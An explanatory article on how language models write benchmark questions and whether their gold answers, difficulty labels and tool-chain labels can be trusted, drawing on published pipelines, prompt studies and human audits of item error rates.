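# Benchmark questions written by language models: can the answers, difficulty labels and tool-chain labels be trusted?

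## What is a model-written benchmark item, and what do its labels claim?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with stored answers that researchers and companies use to compare AI models. People used to write nearly all of these questions, but since about 2023 language models have written a growing share. A developer gives a model a role prompt (an instruction such as "you are a hydrologist writing exam questions") and asks it for questions, answers and a few descriptive labels. The model that produces this material is the writer model, and the models that later take the test are the solvers.

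A benchmark item is a question stored with its answer and labels. The stored answer is called the gold answer, and a solver earns credit by matching it. The labels usually give the question's type and difficulty. Many recent benchmarks let the solver call tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator. Items in these benchmarks often include a tool chain, an ordered list of the tool calls that lead to the answer.

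The following item is invented, including the number in its gold answer.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | On how many days in March 2026 did Bergen get more than 20 mm of rain? |
| Gold answer | 4 |
| Type | multi-step lookup |
| Difficulty | hard |
| Tool chain | geocode, rainfall_history, count |

The tool "geocode" turns a place name into coordinates, "rainfall_history" returns daily totals for those coordinates, and "count" counts the days above a threshold. Real benchmark records are similar. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines an item as a question, a reference answer and metadata that includes the question type and a declared difficulty from L1 to L5. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) attaches to each item a list of available tools and the text, tables or graphs that those tools search.

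### The claim behind each field

To label 4 as the gold answer is to claim that it is correct and that no other answer is. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the generator BenchMaker, calls this property faithfulness and requires both a well-defined question and a correct answer. An item is valid if it is clear, a solver can answer it as posed, and its gold answer is correct.

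The Bergen item meets that standard less well than it appears to. "Bergen" probably means the Norwegian city, but there is also a Bergen in the Netherlands, and Bergen is the Dutch name for the Belgian city of Mons. The Norwegian city has several weather stations. A "day" may run from midnight to midnight or from one morning reading to the next, and wet snow may or may not count as rain. Any of these choices can change which side of the 20 mm threshold a day falls on. A solver that picks another station and correctly reports 5 for it gets no credit.

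In some tasks, the solver has to change something, such as a flight booking, instead of giving an answer. Benchmarks of such tasks often use a final-state check. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes this check as passing a solver if the environment ends up in the same state that the gold sequence of calls would produce. Claiming that such an item is correct then means claiming that a solver can reach that state from the starting data and what the user tells it.

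Developers use "question type" to mean two different things. In BenchBench it means the response format, such as multiple choice with one right option, which anyone can confirm by looking at the question. In *YourBench* (2025), a tool that generates test questions from a user's own documents, the types requested in the prompts include factual, numeric and multi-hop questions. A multi-hop question combines facts from several places. "Multi-step lookup" is a label of this second kind. It names the skill a solver supposedly needs, but reading the question doesn't show whether a solver needs it. If a website publishes a monthly summary with the number of very wet days in Bergen, one search is enough, and the item tests searching rather than multi-step lookup.

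A "hard" label is a prediction that solvers will fail. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, tests whether accuracy drops steadily from easy to medium to hard questions. The labels followed the number of reasoning steps, and accuracy dropped in this way for three of the twelve models.

Counting reasoning steps is only one way to assign a difficulty label. OpenSciToolBench, the 900-question set in *SciToolAgent-Evo* (2026), bases its four levels on the number of tools, from one or two at the lowest level to between five and ten at the highest. Zhuang and colleagues call a question easy if it needs a single piece of information and hard if it needs comparison or calculation over several. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, keep the tool chain fixed and vary the wording. Their "simple" request asks for hotels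 sorted by review score, while the "hard" version asks for hotels with a good record. These methods all describe the question rather than measure how often solvers fail it, so each needs to be tested against actual solvers.

Such a test also has to specify the solvers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), six models tried 2,700 tasks without any tools, to check labels meant to separate tasks that need tools from tasks that do not. On average they solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones, an order consistent with the labels. But Qwen3-32B, the second largest of the six, solved 69.1% of the medium tasks, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved only 37.0% of the easy ones. Difficulty therefore depends on the solver, and measured difficulty means how often a stated group of solvers fails an item. Yuan and colleagues compute it as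 the average error rate of a fixed set of models and then check how closely the labels match it.

Finally, a tool-chain label means that the chain works and, on a stronger reading, that it is needed. A chain works if someone who runs the calls in order, with the right inputs, gets the gold answer, and a developer can check this by running them. A chain is needed if no call is superfluous and no other route leads to the answer, which is far harder to establish. For example, "geocode" is unnecessary if the rainfall service accepts place names, and a solver that can run Python doesn't need "count".

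Benchmark builders disagree about how much of this stronger claim to make. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *ToolLLM*, considered it infeasible to fix one correct path for each test instruction, because the possible paths are endless and the online services change. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position. Its gold chains are minimal sets of executable calls, built so that any other route would normally contain redundant calls. If a solver finds a correct route with fewer calls, its answer still counts as valid.

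### What people do with the labels

The most common use of difficulty labels is to report scores by level. Zhuang and colleagues found that the best tool-using system they tried answered 43.15% of the easy questions and 8.2% of the hard ones, and they attributed the gap to hard questions requiring more complex reasoning about how to combine tools. That explanation depends on the labels separating the two kinds of question correctly. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents* similarly groups results by the length of the gold tool chain, so an error in the chain can put an item in the wrong group.

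Labels also let a user select a subset, such as only the hardest items when comparing strong models. The mix of difficulty levels affects results even for users who never filter, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. Suppose model A solves 90% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while model B solves 84% and 40%. On a test with 90 easy and 10 hard items, A wins by 83.0% to 79.6%. With 50 of each, B wins by 62% to 55%. Sun and colleagues estimated item difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easy to hard. In ten of them, items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to match the even spread. A user can correct for an uneven mix by reweighting the levels, but only if the difficulty labels are accurate.

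The tool chain can also be used to grade the steps a solver takes, as well as its answer. He and colleagues argue that grading only the final answer doesn't show whether a failure came from the wrong tool, order or input. It can also miss a failure, since a model sometimes answers from its own knowledge after calling the wrong tools. They therefore check which tools the solver called, in what order and with what inputs. But if the gold chain contains errors, a solver can lose points for taking a better route. Looser scoring reduces that risk but measures less. The tool-selection score in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents* checks only that each expected tool name appears at least once, and ignores inputs, outputs and exact order.

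Researchers now use reference chains to test graders too. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) contains 3,808 synthetic records, each with a reference chain and one of three difficulty levels. A program scores the solvers' tool calls, and the study compares those scores with the verdicts of language models acting as judges. A faulty chain could make a competent judge look wrong here.

### Item response theory and rank correlation

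Item response theory, a statistical method from human testing, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of solvers together, from a table of right and wrong answers. Its two-parameter form is P(correct) = 1/(1+exp(-a(θ-b))), where θ is the solver's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A solver with θ equal to b has an even chance. With a = 1, a solver two units above b succeeds about 88% of the time and one two units below about 12%. With a = 2, those rates are about 98% and 2%. Sun and colleagues prefer this kind of estimate to a plain failure rate because it accounts for how able the failing models are. They use a one-parameter version, which gives every item the same a. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*,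 fitted both versions to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and rejected the equal-a assumption on all eight. They also found that the estimates are fragile when there are few solvers. When they split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench items that were most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other, or 68% after they added statistical constraints that damp extreme values.

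Discrimination matters here because a bad item can look like a hard one. If the Bergen gold answer is 4 but the correct answer is 5, the best solvers will fail the item most reliably. The item will look hard, but success on it will be unrelated to ability, or even negatively related to it. Zheng and colleagues found that writer models with more broken items tended to produce items that separated strong solvers from weak ones less well, with a correlation of about -0.62. They suspect that many suites appear hard because of invalid or ambiguous questions.

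Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree: 1 means they are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and -1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. The usual version is Spearman's rho. *YourBench* regenerated seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Eight models scored lower on the new questions but ranked in the same order as on the originals, so rho was 1.

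### How the practice spread

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published by Perez and colleagues in 2022, is an early example. Yuan and colleagues group it with generators that relied on existing benchmarks or task-specific designs.

The tool benchmarks of 2023 had models do more of the writing, though at first people still helped make the test items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *API-Bank*, paid people about $8 for each test dialogue and had ChatGPT write the training dialogues at $0.10 each. In ToolQA, ChatGPT drafted question templates, people selected among them, and ordinary code computed the answers. Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT write both the instructions and the chains of calls that solve them. By the end of the year, Shen, Song and colleagues (2023), in *TaskBench*, had used GPT-4 to write user requests based on preselected groups of connected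 tools, for a benchmark of 17,331 samples.

General-purpose generators followed in 2025. *YourBench* starts from any collection of documents, and BenchMaker needs only a written description of what to test. Later papers used newer models to write the items. Zheng and colleagues used gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and several others to produce 16,669 items, and *AgentAtlas* (2026) used Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for a set of 1,342. In October 2026, *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues) moved from single items to whole tests, asking AI agents to build a cheap benchmark that ranks models as an expensive one does.

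Cost explains much of this growth. According to Keren and colleagues, writing even one tool task by hand means composing the instructions, setting up the environment, working out the calls and verifying that the target state is reachable, and strong models quickly saturate the finished benchmarks. BenchMaker, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini as the writer, produced multiple-choice items in a general-knowledge setting for $0.005 and in 0.38 minutes each. At that rate, 500 items cost $2.50 and take a little over three hours if the model writes them one after another. API-Bank's dialogues cost $8 each, 1,600 times as much, though they are a different product and take more work to make. The gap is somewhat smaller with a larger writer: when BenchMaker used GPT-4o to write mathematics problems, each item cost $0.084 and took 1.12 minutes. Prompting GPT-4o mini for the general-knowledge items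 without BenchMaker's additional steps cost $0.002 and took 0.16 minutes per item, so more than half of BenchMaker's half-cent pays for checking and revising the model's first draft.

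## How does a model write the questions, answers and labels?

A prompt for writing benchmark items usually has a role, a description of the task, the attributes the new item should have, sometimes a source text, and an output format. *A ChatGPT-based approach for questions generation in higher education* (2025) gives a similar recipe for multiple-choice exams: role, task, context, example and format, with a role line that begins "You are a lecturer of". The researchers chose these parts by adding and removing them and judging ChatGPT's output themselves. For the Bergen item, a prompt might look like this:

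> You are a hydrologist writing exam questions. Write one question about daily rainfall that a solver can answer with these tools: geocode, rainfall_history, count. Place: a city in Norway. Question type: multi-step lookup. Difficulty: hard. Return a JSON object with the fields question, answer, type, difficulty and tool_chain.

JSON is a plain-text format with named fields, so a program can tell where the answer ends and the next label begins.

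Several fields of the finished item come straight from this prompt. The model copies "multi-step lookup" and "hard" from the request and takes the tool chain from the list it was given. At this stage the difficulty label records only what the developer asked for, and nobody has checked whether the question is hard. The question is ambiguous because the prompt mentions Norway but the question doesn't, and the solver sees only the question. The gold answer is the least reliable field. The prompt doesn't give the rainfall in Bergen, so the model can only guess 4 unless the developer pastes in the daily totals or runs the tool calls.

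A developer who sends the same prompt many times gets many near-copies. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026), in *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, measured this by having four OpenAI models write statements for personality tests. They repeated a basic prompt until each set had at least 60 statements, then used a filter to remove redundant ones. With GPT-5.1 at the study's lowest randomness setting, the filter removed an average of 41 statements per set.

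Pipelines therefore change some of the attributes on every call. Yuan and colleagues have the model list attributes and their possible values, and a program picks values at random for each item. For rainfall questions, the attributes might be the region, the season and the statistic to compute.

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) bases the difficulty level on the solver's earlier answers instead of choosing it at random. The system, which uses GPT-4.1 as the writer, first gives the solver three questions from an existing benchmark. If those have no difficulty labels, each correct answer earns 1.5 points, and the average sets the level of the next question. One correct answer (an average of 0.5) leads to an easy question, two (1.0) to a medium one, and three (1.5) to a hard one. This only works if the model writes harder questions when prompted to, which depends partly on how the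 prompt describes "hard".

### How prompts describe difficulty

Only some descriptions of levels give a developer something to check. *ToolSense* (Hathidara, Sistla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can find the right tools in a large catalogue. Its levels can be checked because they depend on how many tools fit the request.

| Source | How the prompt describes the level | What a developer can check |
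|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, easy | Take content from the passage and blank out part of it | A program can search the passage for the sentence |
| Shi and colleagues, medium | Make the solver comprehend the concepts | Whether one sentence gives the answer away, but not whether the solver needs comprehension |
| Shi and colleagues, hard | Encourage "deep thinking" and complex reasoning | The same as for medium |
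| Yuan and colleagues, 1 to 10 | From early elementary school (1) through PhD student (7) to top human level or beyond (10) | The school levels, against a curriculum or with pupils; the top ones hardly at all |
| Hathidara and colleagues | One matching tool (easy), two or three (medium), four or more (hard) | The number of tools listed, though not whether each one fits |

The easy and hard examples that Shi and colleagues give look different. The easy one asks which virus primarily causes hand, foot and mouth disease. The hard one describes a poisoned patient and the treatment so far, and asks which kind of treatment is probably missing. But a solver that has memorised the treatment protocol for that poison can answer the hard question from recall too, so the text of a question can't guarantee that the solver will do any "deep thinking".

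On the scale from 1 to 10, it isn't clear what separates level 8, "professor", from level 9, "field expert", though a developer could test level 3 items on middle-school pupils. The scale also fits some subjects badly. A ten-year-old with a table of daily totals could count the days above 20 mm in Bergen, which would put the item at level 2, but the item is hard for someone who has to find the table first.

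A model told to write a difficult question can write an easy one if the prompt doesn't define difficulty. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) tell the model to write a difficult question that would test an expert's understanding. One of their printed examples, written by Llama 3.3 70B, is a question about the year in which French naval deployments defended the fortress of Louisbourg. The source passage has almost the same sentence with the year, 1757, in it, so the question is easy by Shi and colleagues' definition.

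Counting the tools a request needs avoids much of this vagueness, but the count is right only if the list of tools is right. Hathidara and colleagues use a program to confirm that every listed tool comes from the set of candidates and that the request doesn't name any of them. A language model then judges whether the request sounds natural, fits its level and has the right tools attached. Three people also picked the matching tools for 100 requests, choosing from 14 candidates per request. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.84 for easy requests to 0.75 for hard ones. Hathidara and colleagues take this as evidence that the levels reflect real difficulty. It could equally mean that the longer tool lists are less certain, since they require a hard request to have an ambiguous goal.

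### Writing from memory and writing from documents

In Yuan and colleagues' BenchMaker, the model works from memory, and its input can be a single word such as "Algebra". This suits mathematics, where the model can work out the answer to a problem it has just invented, but not the Bergen question, which needs rainfall records that the model can't derive by reasoning.

Even where the model can derive the answer, an invented scenario may not make sense. One of BenchMaker's printed examples, about an architect and a row of balconies, refers to a diagram, though the item is text only. Each balcony's area is given as the integral of 3x² + 2x + 1 from 0 to 2, and the task is to find the probability that a randomly chosen balcony is larger than 8 square metres. The integral is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14, so every balcony has an area of 14 square metres and the probability is 1. The gold answer is correct, but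 the item contains no real question about probability.

Generators that work from documents give the model the facts in the text. In Majurski and Matuszek's method, the model proposes topics from each section of a document, then writes one question per topic, with an answer and an explanation of why the answer is right. The solver never sees the explanation, which serves only to discourage wrong answers. They argue that writing a question with the text at hand is much easier than answering it without the text. The writer can therefore produce questions that it would fail without the text. It loses that advantage if the solver also gets the text.

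*YourBench* adds a summary of the whole document to each chunk of text, because a chunk such as a table may mean little by itself. For multi-hop questions, the model gets several chunks at once. The prompt specifies question types and difficulty levels such as "advanced", but the model can write more questions for a rich passage than for a thin one. The model must also quote the exact words that support each answer. A program scores how closely the characters in each quotation match the chunk, and keeps the item if its quotations' average score is above 0.85.

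This check catches invented quotations, but it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the answer. Suppose the source for the Bergen item is a table of daily totals. The model could accurately quote four rows above 20 mm but miss a fifth, so the quotations would pass the check and the gold answer would still be wrong. The check is much stronger for questions whose answer is stated in the text, such as the date of the Louisbourg campaign. Documents also let a developer use material published after the solvers were trained, which makes the solvers less likely to answer from memory.

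### BenchMaker step by step

BenchMaker adds many steps to a simple prompt. The writer model, GPT-4o mini by default, first expands the developer's request into descriptions of the task, the questions and the answer options. Later prompts include these descriptions below a line describing the model as "a knowledgeable benchmark creator".

Randomly chosen attributes made the wording and subject matter of a mathematics test more varied. Yuan and colleagues also looked at which of twelve solver models got each item right, because items that test different skills should be hard for different models. Variety did not increase by this measure. Moving a problem from a bakery to a railway station, for example, changes its wording but not the skill it tests.

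The model then drafts the question, works out the answer and writes plausible wrong options, checking its work at each stage and starting again if it finds a fault. In an earlier attempt, Yuan and colleagues had the model check only finished items, which helped slightly in mathematics and hardly at all with general knowledge.

The model then answers the question several times. If its most common answer differs from the gold answer, it compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses one. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Qwen-Plus, score the soundness of the mathematics items on a scale where the human-written benchmark gets 1. Items with varied attributes and wording scored 0.62. The staged checks raised this to 0.92, and the comparison of answers raised it to 1.02. The comparison still misses any mistake that the model makes every time, because its repeated answers then agree with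 the wrong gold answer.

The repeated attempts also provide a new difficulty label, β = m/T, where m is the number of attempts out of T that miss the gold answer. Three misses in ten attempts give 0.3. This label replaces the requested level from 1 to 10, which had proved a poor guide to what solvers found hard. The new label is measured, but only from the attempts of the model that wrote the question.

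To get harder items, BenchMaker shows the model eight earlier items with a high β and asks for one that is harder still. If it always showed the same eight, the model would imitate them, so an item's label shrinks as the item is reused:

adjusted β = β × 0.9^(t/8)

Here t is the number of times the item has already been used as an example. An item with a β of 0.8 has an adjusted value of 0.72 after eight uses and 0.65 after sixteen. The program takes the 16 items with the highest adjusted values, draws eight at random and shuffles their order. It also gradually adds requirements that the model suggested for harder items, such as more than six reasoning steps or a rare topic.

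On the mathematics test, the twelve solvers at first failed 51.5% of the hardest fifth of the items. Showing hard examples raised this to 68.3%, and adding the requirements raised it to 76.8%. Most of these solvers were small or old, including Vicuna 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so we can't tell from these figures how a 2026 model would do. The soundness score also fell from 1.02 to 0.93, and some of the extra failures may come from faulty items. The method itself may add to this problem, because an item with a wrong gold answer that passes the checks gets a high β, and the program may use it as an example for later items.

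Showing the model examples also encourages repetition. BenchMaker has the model write five candidates each time and keeps the one whose word frequencies differ most from those of the examples. A question with the same solution as an example can still be chosen if its wording is different enough. YourBench instead converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups questions whose numbers are very similar, and keeps one from each group. It weights that question by the size of the group, so one kept from a group of seven counts seven times in the final score. This gives more weight to whatever the writer models tend to ask about.

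A simpler remedy is to put the earlier items into the prompt and tell the model not to repeat them. When Russell-Lasalandra and Golino did this with GPT-5.1, their filter removed an average of 2.3 statements per set, compared with 35.9 under the basic prompt. The improved prompt also included an expert role and sample statements, but these had little effect on redundancy without the list. At the highest randomness setting, however, GPT-4o's statements matched their intended categories less well with the list than with the basic prompt.

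### What the role line contributes

In the same study, Russell-Lasalandra and Golino tested the role line by comparing two prompts with the same detailed instructions, one of which also told the model that it was an expert psychometrician and test developer. They used software to group the statements by meaning, then measured how well the groups matched the categories the model had been writing for, with 100 as a perfect match. After filtering, the average over the four models was 93.63 without the role and 93.51 with it. For GPT-5.1, the newest of the four, the figures were 94.50 and 94.59.

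One reason may be that the role text mostly repeated the instructions, which already named the trait and asked for high quality. Similarly, "You are a hydrologist" adds little to a prompt that already asks for a question about rainfall. However, the study can't show whether a role makes answers more accurate, because personality statements have no gold answers.

In *Prompting Strategies for Language Model-Based Item Generation in K-12 Education*, Amini, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025) tested role prompts on questions that do have answers, though with older models. GPT-3.5 and a specially trained version of Gemma 2B wrote multiple-choice questions about prefixes, suffixes and roots for pupils in grades 3 to 5. The role prompts told the model to consider each question as a teacher, a student and a psychometrician. GPT-4.1 scored the questions out of 5 after seeing examples of expert ratings.

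| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3.35 | 3.58 |
| Reasoning, with roles | 3.47 | 3.92 |
| Reasoning in set steps | 3.55 | 4.08 |
| Reasoning in set steps, with roles | 2.87 | 4.01 |

Adding roles to the plain reasoning prompt helped both models. With the stepwise prompt, roles made little difference to Gemma, but GPT-3.5's score for correct gold answers fell from 0.75 to 0.59 out of 1 when roles were added. Amini and colleagues suggest that complicated role instructions need careful tuning. Yuan and colleagues tried personas to make BenchMaker's items more varied, but found them not particularly effective for mathematics.

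Most other tests of role prompts have models answer questions rather than write them, but they are somewhat relevant because a writer model has to answer its own question to produce the gold answer. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.390 with no role and 4.373 with a general expert role. With the expert role, scores for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82, clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72, and accuracy stayed at 4.05. If the same trade-off occurs in question writing, an expert role could make test questions sound more professional but harder to understand.

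Results on questions with fixed answers vary more. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared expert roles with a plain instruction to think step by step across 20 models. With a role, GPT-4.1 rose from 87.2% to 94.4% on OpenBookQA, a test of common-sense reasoning, but fell from 87.0% to 85.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 64.6% to 40.0% on OpenBookQA. The comparison somewhat favours roles for the larger OpenAI models, because Khan and colleagues gave them whichever of eight roles had worked best for GPT-4o mini. A technical report from Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found no expert persona that reliably improved any model's score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

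These studies give no reason to trust an item more because the prompt told the model to write as an expert. Such a line takes little effort to add and may help with a particular model and prompt, but a developer would have to test whether it does.

### Revising the prompt

The first version of a prompt rarely works well. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) describe in detail how they improved theirs. They used the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two reading tests that people had written. DROP is about quantities, and CondaQA is about the implications of negation. For example, if a passage says a fire destroyed nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car, a good CondaQA question asks whether he could use his guitar afterwards.

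Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4 Turbo the instructions that the original crowdworkers had received. It followed them poorly, so the team wrote new prompts from scratch. The CondaQA prompt told the model to find what the passage negates, reverse the negation, consider what the negation implies, and only then write a question. For each promising prompt, one researcher read 16 results and counted those that met the original tests' guidelines. With the new prompts, only six of 16 questions passed for CondaQA (37.5%) and four of 16 for DROP (25%).

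The results improved when the model wrote eight questions for each passage and only the first to pass a set of filters was kept. Each filter was another call to a language model with a narrow task, such as checking that the question had a permitted type of answer. For CondaQA, a filter against questions that simply restated the negation was crucial. For DROP, the useful filters rejected questions that needed only one part of the passage, combined several questions in one, or relied on outside facts such as the rules of a sport.

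Gill and colleagues also improved the DROP prompt by listing nine kinds of reasoning, including subtraction, comparison and counting, and having the model write a question of each kind and rank the results. When they then tried the equivalent for CondaQA, with a list of kinds of common-sense reasoning, the share of valid questions fell drastically. A technique that works for one test may therefore damage another, even when the same model writes the questions and the same people revise the prompt.

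The final DROP prompt passed on all 16 questions in the small check, but on only 88.7% in a larger sample of 100. This difference isn't surprising, because a prompt that produces valid questions 88.7% of the time still has about a 15% chance of passing on all 16, and the chance of seeing at least one perfect score grows with each prompt a developer tries. Gill and colleagues found the lower rate only because they kept checking questions after the small check. In total, they checked 421 questions and 926 edited questions or passages by hand.

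## How many of the questions and gold answers are sound?

A solver can lose credit on the Bergen item in four ways that have nothing to do with its ability.

| Defect | On the Bergen item |
|---|---|
| Wrong gold answer | The question names a station whose records show five days above 20 mm, but the gold answer is 4 |
| Two defensible answers | One station had four such days and another had five, and the question names neither |
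| Not answerable from the source | The source gives only the total rainfall for the month |
| Correct answer rejected | The solver answers "four days", and the scorer accepts only "4" |

The first three defects make the item invalid. In the last case, the item is valid, but the scoring program makes a mistake that lowers the solver's score.

Wrong gold answers can look plausible. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a question about the half-life of the muon, an unstable particle. The question's human author wrote 2.197 microseconds from memory, but that is the muon's mean lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. After a language model flagged the mistake, the author kept the number and changed the question.

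When a question has two defensible answers, the cause is often a convention it doesn't state. Suppose a question asks whether any day in Bergen had more than 20 mm of rain, and 24 mm fell in one night, half of it before midnight. The answer is no if days run from midnight to midnight, but yes if they run from one morning reading to the next. Physicists who audited six benchmarks for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a question about the lowest energy of a small magnetic system. The question doesn't give the formula for the energy, and two standard conventions lead to answers that differ by a factor of four.

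One of BenchMaker's printed examples has four defensible answers. A man wins an award for an event his sister organised, but doesn't thank her. The question asks how she is most likely to respond. In all four options she congratulates him and then says she feels overlooked. The gold answer is C, but nothing in the story makes it more likely than the others.

Whether a question is answerable depends on what information and tools the solver has. A solver with web search could find the daily totals that the source lacks.

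Scorers can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the gold answer. On a physics question about the tension in a rope, the benchmark's own scorer gave GPT-5.6-Sol zero for P/(3√6) because the gold answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Stanford AI Lab describes a similar scorer that accepts "4" but not "$4.00". Its reviewers found about 30 faults among the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 28 of them in the scoring.

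Developers who start from existing questions also inherit any mistakes in them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) into later benchmarks, where the same error sometimes appeared in many generated variants of one question. Translation can also introduce errors by changing which answer is correct, according to *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model.

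### Model-written items

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, write questions for two reading tests. With the final prompts, 72.8% of 114 negation questions and 88.7% of about 100 numerical questions followed the original guidelines. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at about 64% to 80% for the negation questions and about 81% to 94% for the numerical ones. One researcher made all the judgments and assessed only the questions, so these rates don't measure how often the gold answers would be wrong.

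In a larger human check for *YourBench*, 20 annotators rated 2,000 questions written by 26 models. Each question received three ratings, and by majority vote about 85% were judged valid. The rate was 96% for o3-mini, 93% for Gemma 3 27B and 81% for Qwen2.5 32B, all models from 2025 or earlier. If each model contributed an equal share, that is about 77 questions each, which is too few to distinguish o3-mini's rate from one of 91%.

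The annotators saw the source text and the gold answer, but they judged whether the question was clear, answerable from the text and sensible. A clear question with a wrong gold answer could therefore pass. The annotators also disagreed fairly often. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.71. If about 85% of the individual ratings were "valid", two annotators agreed on roughly 78% of questions.

Yuan and colleagues read 80 random BenchMaker items written by GPT-4o mini and found six faulty ones (7.5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 15%). Three had a wrong gold answer and three had no correct option. When a language model was the judge, items from this generator scored about as well as human-written ones for soundness.

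Zheng and colleagues report how many items their automatic checks removed when newer models wrote the questions. The rate ranged from 3.5% for gpt-5-mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. It also varied by subject and language. For example, the checks removed 6.4% of Llama 4 Maverick's English computer-science items and 23.9% of its Chinese ones. These figures include formatting failures and any items the checking models wrongly rejected.

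Two people also reviewed 146 of the items, and at least one of them found a fatal flaw in five (3.4%). They gave the same verdict on 97.3% of the items, almost always that the item had no fatal flaw. The counts imply that they both flagged only one of the five. Because they agreed so little on what counts as a fatal flaw, 3.4% is a rough figure.

The models that wrote these questions all date from 2025. Zheng and colleagues found only a moderate link between how well a model answers questions and how well it writes them, with a rank correlation of about 0.37. On the English computer-science test, their checks removed 9.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's items and 4.3% of those by the smaller gpt-5-mini. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) used GPT-5 to write several kinds of question. GPT-5 performed poorly on one task involving ambiguous questions, and annotators had to rewrite many of them substantially.

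Several other 2026 benchmarks include human audits. *CreativeBench* (2026) contains automatically built coding problems. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) describes Korean speech tests that AI agents built, two of them from English questions. *KLEAR* (2026) uses a model to turn existing questions into new Korean ones. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) covers cancer treatment. Its audit sampled only items that every tested model had failed.

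| Benchmark | Items people checked | What they checked | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CreativeBench* | 300 | The test program is correct and fits the problem | 89.1% |
| *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* | 178 and 57, from the first two sets | The item has enough evidence for one clear answer | 92.1% and 86.0% |
| *KLEAR* | About 301 | Every annotator passes the item on five criteria | About 84% before revision |
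| *A collective capability boundary* | 80 | The gold answer is clinically correct | 96.3% to 97.5% |

The cancer result is the most encouraging, because wrong gold answers should be most common among items that no model gets right. Two oncologists agreed that the gold answer was wrong in two of the 80 items, and one of them objected to one more. But a gold answer can be clinically correct even when another treatment is equally defensible, so this audit could miss ambiguous items.

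The KLEAR figure is inferred from the published counts, in which 252 items seem to have passed at once and 49 went back for revision. The pipeline started with 1,964 candidates and ended with 287. One stage kept only questions that a test model answered wrongly, so the low yield isn't an error rate.

*QUEST* (2026), which makes training tasks for research agents, reports a still higher rate of 99%. Its pipeline writes the scoring criteria first and derives the question from them, so that the question fits them. Annotators checked the tasks after automatic filtering and found one question that failed because its wording no longer matched the criteria.

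### Human-written benchmarks

Widely used human-written tests also have errors, so an error rate of 10% is less bad than it sounds. *Jais 3* cites an estimate of 6.49% for MMLU. For GSM8K, Stanford AI Lab counts 88 invalid questions out of 997 (8.8%), although it gives the rate as up to 5% in its summary.

The error rate can be much higher. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The reviewers found errors in 68 tasks (34%). BIRD's maintainers changed 21 of these in a November 2025 update and left the other 47 unchanged.

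Ansari and colleagues separated faulty questions and gold answers from faulty scoring and from real mistakes by GPT-5.6-Sol.

| Benchmark | Questions considered | Faulty items | Scorer errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 30 | not available | 2 |
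| CritPt | 56 | 21 | not available | 5 |

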